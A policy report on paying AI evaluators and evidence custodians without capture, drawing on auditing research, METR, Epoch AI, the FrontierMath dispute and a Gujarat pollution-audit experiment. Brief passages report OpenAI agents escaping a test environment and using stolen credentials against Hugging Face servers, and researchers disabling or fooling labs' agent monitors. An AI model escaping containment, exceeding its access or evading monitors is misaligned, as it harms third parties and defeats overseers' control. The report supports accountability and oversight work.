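# Paying AI Evidence Custodians Without Compromising Their Independence

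## What AI evidence custodians do and how payment can bias them

An AI evidence custodian is a body that holds records of how AI systems and their developers behave, so that others can rely on those records. These relying parties may be regulators, courts, insurers, customers or members of the public. The company whose conduct the records describe is the watched party, and the custodian does not serve it. A verifier, such as an auditor or evaluator, checks claims about AI conduct and reports a finding. One organisation can be both verifier and custodian.

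Both jobs cost money, and the obvious payer is the party being watched. In financial auditing and credit rating, that party usually chooses its watcher and pays it directly. Auditors call this arrangement "auditee pays", and rating agencies call it "issuer pays". A watcher that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please that company.

No licensed profession of AI evidence custodians exists, and AI verifiers are only slightly more established. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme, and they guessed that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most capable models. One US state has a statute on AI verifiers, but participation is voluntary and the statute gives verifiers no power to compel access from companies that stay out (*The Law of Stop*,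 2026). Evidence on how payment affects custodians therefore has to come from other fields, and from AI evaluators such as the non-profit METR.

### What a custodian keeps

System logs are the largest class of records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what the log of an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools with little supervision) should capture: inputs, each use of a tool with its settings, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. A custodian may also keep evaluation results, incident records and audit working papers, which are the notes and test data behind an auditor's opinion.

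*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sketches a case in which a regulator investigating an incident can save only transcripts and the provider's reported version labels, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A hash of the model could help show which model was running, but only someone who holds the model can compute it.

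The party being monitored initially holds nearly all of this material. Under the Singapore guidance, developers build the logging and deployers configure it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes, as an accountant would, that an auditor has to test such records for integrity and completeness because the entity under audit produced them.

A fatal crash in Florida shows what can happen when the watched party controls the only accessible copy of the evidence. In April 2019 a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The car immediately sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post story by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have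 the data. In October 2024 a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the data in a copy of the car's computer, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy", and the judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional.

When the party being watched holds the only record, outsiders can't tell a blunder from a cover-up. The plaintiffs could raise that question only because the highway patrol still had the car's control units. If a custodian had kept its own copy from 2019, neither the company's search nor its motives would have mattered.

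Company-held records are still useful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report from a US Commerce Department agency, acknowledges that a company assessing itself has the best access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice, but adds that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Moving records to an outside custodian also creates privacy risks, because logs contain users' data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even after organisations had replaced names with codes. A custodian will therefore sometimes have a good reason to refuse a request for records, but it can also use privacy as an excuse to refuse.

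### Keeping a record and judging it

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audit regimes in nine settings, from aviation to medical software. It divides an audit into three tasks that different people can do: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In cybersecurity audits of US nuclear plants, public bodies and the operators' staff both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

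The split between keeping records and judging them matters for payment because the two jobs fail differently. A record keeper can lose a record, alter it or refuse to release it, while someone judging the record can soften the finding even if the record is perfect. If a custodian hashes each record on arrival and lodges the hashes with an outside witness, later tampering can be detected. Hashing the records won't show that an auditor changed "serious weakness" in the first draft to "area for improvement" in the last one.

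*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns the distinction into a grading scheme. It scores an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls and pays the auditor, on who could have altered the evidence, and on whether an AI system used as auditor shares components with the AI system under audit. A separate firm that the watched party engages and pays scores 2 on the first scale. A firm appointed and paid by another party, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. Logs under the AI provider's control score only 1 for evidence, since the provider can rewrite them. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so a better payment arrangement does little where the records are bad. For example, a regulator-appointed auditor that runs the watched party's own model on self-reported logs gets a zero.

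Sound custody does not guarantee a complete record either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that took readings of several thousand public web addresses and found that 74 of them stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the firm's instrument. The hashes of those 74 readings were genuine but covered only the first part of each page.

It is harder to say how much the payer matters by comparison. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume in their numerical model that an auditor paid by the watched party reports 90% of the faults it finds, while one appointed by a regulator reports all of them. The true gap could be much wider or close to zero.

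### The routes to capture

A watcher is captured when it serves the interests of the party it watches instead of those of the parties relying on it. This can happen without a bribe. Three of the routes to capture described below come from *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a study of US auditing after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

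The first is the choice of watcher. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and auditors know it. Stein and colleagues describe auditors chosen by the watched party as "lenient for re-selection", while auditors appointed by a public body have to show quality to be appointed again.

Repeat fees make that choice matter more. Moore and colleagues describe "low-balling", in which an auditor offers a discount to win a client and expects to profit in later years. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to spread their fees across.

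Firms paid to monitor others can come to earn more from side business than from monitoring. By 1999, consulting and other non-audit work brought the major US accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. Moore and colleagues concede that studies disagree on whether this work biased the firms' audits. The prospect of a future job can also influence individual auditors. Staff moved between Andersen and Enron, and an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a personal reason to be agreeable, whatever the firm's policy.

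Depending on others for access can bias a custodian even when no money is involved. AI evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for models, data and staff time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. A custodian would be in the same position if the party it watches could cut off its access to logs, even if a charity funded the custodian.

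Public bodies are also vulnerable to pressure from whoever controls their budgets. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed banning auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. The accounting firms did not fund the SEC, but they lobbied Congress, which controlled its budget. Forty-six members of Congress called or wrote to question the plan, and some threatened to withdraw SEC funding. Levitt settled for a rule requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors.

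### When honest reporting pays

A simple condition ties most of these routes together. Suppose a verifier has found something damaging and must decide whether to report it. On money alone, honesty is at least as good a bet as silence when

q × L ≥ r × V

Here q is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and L is what the verifier loses if they do (fines, damages, its licence and its other clients). r is the chance that the verifier loses the client because of an adverse finding, and V is the future profit from that client.

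Suppose, for illustration, that a developer brings its verifier a profit of $2 million a year and the verifier expects to keep the work for five years, so V is $10 million (ignoring interest). If reporting an adverse finding has an even chance of losing the client, r is 0.5 and reporting it honestly lowers the verifier's expected profit by $5 million. The table gives the loss L that would offset the temptation to hide the finding. Its second row covers the case where the client no longer chooses the verifier and r falls close to zero.

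| Invented example, V = $10 million | L needed if q = 5% | L needed if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses: r = 0.5, $5 million at stake | $100 million | $10 million |
| Someone else chooses: r = 0.01, $100,000 at stake | $2 million | $200,000 |

The $100 million cell is troubling because a young evaluation company or a small non-profit does not have that much to lose, so no court could impose the calculated penalty. Legislatures can also reduce L. A 1995 US law, passed with the accounting industry's support, cut auditors' exposure in securities fraud cases by making them liable only for their own share of the damage.

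Raising q looks more practical. One way is the back-check, in which someone else repeats a random sample of inspections to test whether the first reports were true. Similarly, an outside witness to a custodian's hashes makes it possible to check for tampering. Lowering r has a larger effect in the example. Moore and colleagues proposed doing this for auditing in 2006. A company would hire an audit firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, could not fire it during the term, and would then have to change firms. Barring side business would reduce V.

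With a low r, a verifier loses nothing by reporting a fault, but it also loses nothing if it never looks for one, so somebody still has to check the quality of its work.

### Bias that its holder does not notice

The condition describes a verifier who knows the truth and calculates whether to tell it. Economists had modelled auditor independence in a similar way, as a choice between an honest audit and collusion with the client. In a 2006 article, Moore and colleagues argue that most compromised auditors never face that choice, because they do not see that their judgment has shifted. They call this process moral seduction. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look much harder for flaws in the evidence against it, and experiments find this in professionals as well as laypeople.

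On this account, the auditor's task adds to the bias. Auditors approve or reject the client's figures instead of producing their own, and people will approve a biased proposal that they would not have made themselves. Small concessions also lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who allows a borderline practice in the first year and excuses something slightly worse in the second to stay consistent. In the third year, the auditor endorses a plain violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors. By the fourth, the auditor and client are working together to hide what happened in previous years.

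Three of the same researchers tested part of this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They gave 139 auditors at a large US firm five ambiguous accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The gap is modest, but so was the manipulation, a line in a questionnaire about an imaginary employer. The auditors had also just come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and had signed a consent form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, so they had good reason to guard against bias.

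In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company, which a panel of experts valued at $14 million. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private estimate and could earn a bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but on average they were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned a share of the outcome, and some could win future business from the person they advised. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates.

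With only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. The agents were also advocates for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to be. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a flat fee is enough while the person earning it works for the watched party. If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will do less than the condition predicts, because people who believe their own reports don't think they have anything to hide. Having someone other than the watched party choose the watcher should help with both deliberate and unconscious bias. Disclosing the conflict of interest may not help. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers gave more slanted advice when the listener knew about the conflict.

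Nelson, an accounting scholar, did not accept the case for reform, replying that the profession deserved trust and that more data should come first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson had a point about the data, since they acknowledged having only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. A direct field test came only later, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

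## AI evaluators and their funding today

Most of the bodies that check frontier developers are funded by donations or governments, so they seem to have avoided the problem that Moore and colleagues described in auditing. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It was previously open to donations from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

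METR gets its money from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Audacious Project (a philanthropic programme at TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled charitable funds. The UK AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. AI companies give METR free use of their models, in an amount METR calls significant, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew this free access, METR would have to pay for it, though donors could in principle cover the cost.

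Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits and help set standards for them. AVERI may run pilot audits but does not plan to become an auditing firm. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* names donors including the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the insurer AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI credits for using their models.

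Brundage defends the gifts from lab employees by saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He may well be right about their motives, but AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so some of these donors probably own stock in the companies that AVERI wants audited. The insurer has the opposite interest, since it writes standards that auditors would check.

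Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Developers can't cut the institute's income, but it has no legal right to test their models without their consent. The department also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore uses of AI in public services. A minister who wanted those partnerships to go well could pressure the institute by threatening its budget, much as members of Congress did to the SEC.

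Apollo Research is a London group that tests whether AI models deceive their users. It started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy, and has tested OpenAI models before release. It is unclear how much, if anything, developers pay Apollo for such tests.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures and forecasts AI progress, openly works for companies it studies. Its *Funders* lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it does not subsidise its partners, and it spends any profit on its mission. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give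 it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This hedge is sensible for a forecasting group, but an audit firm could not hold shares in its clients.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture comes closest to the conventional auditing model. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic to attack its newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better and does not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It therefore has commercial reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic, as accounting firms did when they sold consulting to the companies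 they audited.

### The FrontierMath episode

The best-documented dispute about money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support.

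Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know where the money came from. When this became public in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

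OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions. Epoch was preparing 50 more for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. That version differed from the one in the December announcement, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show whether OpenAI cheated.

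The harm came from the contract more than from any pressure on Epoch's scoring. OpenAI paid for the test, held most of the answers, announced its own result and could prevent Epoch from telling anyone about the arrangement. Honest work by Epoch could not have fixed this, because people relying on the result did not know there was an arrangement to ask about.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. The held-back solutions matter more because they let Epoch check a score without trusting the company's promise. Epoch still works with OpenAI. Its 2026 projects include an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI and work on a tool for verifying answers to a newer set of open problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for a pilot of that set.

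### What access costs

An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose access to models. For METR, V in the condition for honest reporting is the chance to examine the next unreleased model, and r is the probability that a harsh report ends that chance. Dependence on access is hard to quantify, but METR's published terms show how it works.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and METR says it accepts no compensation for the work. It partnered with the model's developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families whose weights anyone could download. METR can test a closed model without the developer's help once the public can use it, but it needs permission to see an unreleased model or a company's internal monitoring.

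The terms of that permission have improved. METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under confidentiality agreements, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It has since asked people not to describe that work as an audit. Some later agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports to the developer for approval.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company could veto the final report, and each saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and aimed to repeat the assessment periodically, so that a developer's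 release schedule would no longer determine the timing.

Any company could also withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, but a fifth could have joined and withdrawn without readers knowing. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

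METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Each of these omissions may have been reasonable. But if Moore and colleagues are right about unconscious bias, an evaluator who needs a company's goodwill will easily conclude that criticism of that company is "not solidly defensible". METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

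Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access much like that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied the team with equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right on that point, since a bank supervisor's powers come from the law, not the bank.

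METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

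That reason is plausible, because rivals would want to know how a leading company speeds up its research, but outsiders can't test whether it is true. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than the 2023 terms, under which anything could have been left out without readers knowing. But readers still can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. If an evidence custodian held a sealed copy of the full report and its supporting material, a regulator or court could at least check the reasoning later.

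Dependence on access has not stopped METR from publishing a developer's weaknesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Despite this finding, Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October than it had before. But Anthropic has publicly committed to outside evaluation, and a less committed company might react differently.

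METR's internal rules limit its staff as well. METR described its confidentiality measures in February 2026. It tells employees not to comment on labs based on non-public information, and they use animal codenames for unreleased models even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. These rules protect secrets that developers would otherwise refuse to share, but they also mean that the people best placed to observe a company's conduct can rarely talk about it outside an official report.

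Keeping evidence confidential also costs money. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A custodian that stored several developers' logs would be a far more attractive target.

### Rules for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluation groups founded in December 2025, has begun to write common rules. AVERI is a founding member, and staff from AVERI and METR contributed to the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle, for example, when companies should give auditors access to information about a model's training. Neither the forum nor AVERI can compel a developer to follow such rules.

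Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not own equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the ban on company funding more clearly than Accenture does, but anyone who works on Anthropic's premises with its equipment will find it hard to show operational independence. The larger weakness is that Anthropic wrote the criteria and decides who meets them. A standard would be more effective if an outside body applied it and if it covered the right to publish as closely as it covered funding.

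### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need the company's employees to talk to them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust, said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. It did not specify the information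 involved.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was part of his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

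These accounts conflict on motive but are compatible on much else. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something he had no permission to share, and a company that lets evaluators in has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company. A company could also use a real but minor breach as a pretext. Neither side has made enough public to establish which of these happened.

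The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who don't know what they may share have good reason to tell an evaluator less. A written agreement could reduce this problem by listing what employees may give the evaluator and protecting those who keep to the list. A record of what they sent, kept outside the company, would help settle later disputes.

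METR's work with OpenAI produced at least one more public report. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Although OpenAI was strict with its own staff, METR was still able to publish findings that were unwelcome to the company.

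### Whether donations are enough

METR's *Why donate?* argues that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Spreading the funding should help because no single donor can then threaten the organisation's survival. Epoch AI, however, relies heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50 million in gifts for which Epoch lists an amount. These figures leave out Epoch's contract earnings and smaller donations, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. Still, losing Coefficient Giving would be a disaster for Epoch, while losing any one AI company's business probably would not. METR names its donors but not the amounts they gave, so it is harder to judge how widely its own funding is spread.

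Donors may also have stakes in the companies. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, alleges that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Good Ventures, the foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, holds a large amount of Anthropic stock and funds much of the field. He even says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR contradicts this, stating that it takes no money from AI companies. Its published list of donors does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, through which Good Ventures gives most of its AI money. However, the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that have their own donors.

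The worry fits other cases better. Coefficient Giving supports both Epoch and AVERI. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, has given directly to Epoch. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to METR and Epoch. These links put less pressure on evaluators than an audit fee would, because a donor with shares would have to notice an adverse finding, care about its effect on the share price and then cut a grant in response. Donors of this kind also tend to give because they fear what AI might do, so any pressure from them could favour alarming findings as easily as comforting ones. Bass alleges that evaluators both shield Anthropic's value and exaggerate the dangers of AI. Disclosing donors' holdings would let readers judge the conflict of interest, but disclosure alone would not remove either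 bias.

Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest that don't involve money. METR has acknowledged in a report that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. In a field of a few hundred specialists, a strict ban on social ties might leave no qualified people to do the work. It would be more practical to keep people with close ties to a company off that company's assessment.

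Funding is less scarce than it was. The table compares the sums that METR, Epoch, Kahn and Stanciuc report. These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so the comparison shows only their rough scale.

| Work | Money reported | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Donors |
| Epoch AI | $26.7 million in listed gifts, January to October 2026 | Donors, 98% of it from Coefficient Giving |
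| METR | About $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026 | Donors |
| Accenture's partnership with Anthropic | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years | Anthropic and Accenture |

Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, it would come to $200 million a year. That is under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% limits that other professions use. But those limits apply to the whole firm. The Accenture unit that evaluates Anthropic might get nearly all its income from this one client, and its managers' careers could depend on keeping it.

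The non-profits spend much of their money on people. AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years is about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. If the six people working inside Anthropic all came from the technical staff, they would make up about a quarter of it. Covering four companies at the same level would take nearly all the technical staff and leave almost nobody to develop new tests.

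AI companies compete with evaluators for the same specialists. Kahn notes that the companies often lure away people with the mix of skills that AI auditing needs. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, but a non-profit can't offer shares that might multiply in value. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worked for evaluators, Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Such moves can spread good safety practice inside a company, but they also create the same conflict as the moves between Andersen and Enron, and donor funding doesn't remove it.

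METR has said that developers' reluctance to share access and information limits its work more than its own capacity or expertise does. Larger donations would let it hire more people but would not oblige any developer to give them access or information.

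## Pollution and vehicle inspectors: tests of who chooses and who pays

The evidence on AI evaluators comes from contract terms and a few public disputes, but factory pollution auditors have been studied in an experiment. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year study, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some auditors worked for the plants they inspected, and others, often from the same audit firms, did not.

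Gujarat's High Court had required outside audits since 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each plant with a high potential for pollution had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator a report. The rules required auditors to hold specified degrees and renew their certification every two years, and they let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants still chose their auditors, but a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, similar to the fixed terms Moore and colleagues proposed for accountants.

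Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and low fees are a likely reason. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for a year's audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

In an earlier working paper of the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) model this market. In simplified notation, the extra amount a plant must pay for a false report instead of a true one is

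q × L − N

As in the condition for honest reporting, q is the chance of discovery and L is the resulting loss. Here L is the future business an auditor loses if the regulator strikes them off. N is the extra business that a reputation for leniency brings. When q is close to zero, the result is negative, so a false report costs less than a true one. A polluting plant compares this price with the cost of cleaning up and the fine for a bad report, and picks the cheapest.

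### The experiment

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to use private auditors under the scheme. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them were randomly assigned to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test a pool that the plants paid into.

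Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks, adjusting for how much each pollutant normally varied. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

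### Detecting false reports

To measure cheating under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to get true readings from a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. These visits took place during the last audit season. The auditors had no warning, and the results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay.

The clearest case is suspended particulate matter, the dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but back-checks found only 41% of readings within it.

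The auditors' figures were also suspiciously similar. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that band. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The back-checkers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a passing but unremarkable number for clean and dirty plants alike because this was cheaper than measuring.

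Saving effort does not fully explain the misreporting. In the 2012 working paper, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors misreported most often on the pollutants for which the regulator most often cited plants, and several of these were water pollutants that are cheap to test. Auditors were distorting the results that could hurt their clients most, and an AI verifier under similar pressure would probably do the same.

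### Effects on reports and pollution

| | Plant hired its own auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average payment for a year's audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more dust readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did.

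Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Reports from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the plant was in the new system, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the experiment. Comparing each report with its back-check gave a within-firm estimate in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

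Moore and colleagues argued that auditors who depend on a client cannot simply decide to be impartial, because bias can be unconscious. The Gujarat firms changed their reports almost as soon as their incentives changed, but this does not refute the argument, since inventing a dust reading is deliberate. Unconscious bias should matter more when an auditor has to interpret ambiguous evidence, as AI evaluators often do.

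About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

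The regulator's penalties help to explain this pattern, because honest reports changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

A parallel trial tested whether more frequent inspections would also work. It more than doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo and colleagues to the study's funder. Citations rose from 0.15 to 0.35 per plant, but the costliest penalties hardly increased. In the preliminary results, pollution fell about half as much as it did under the audit reform, and the fall was not statistically significant.

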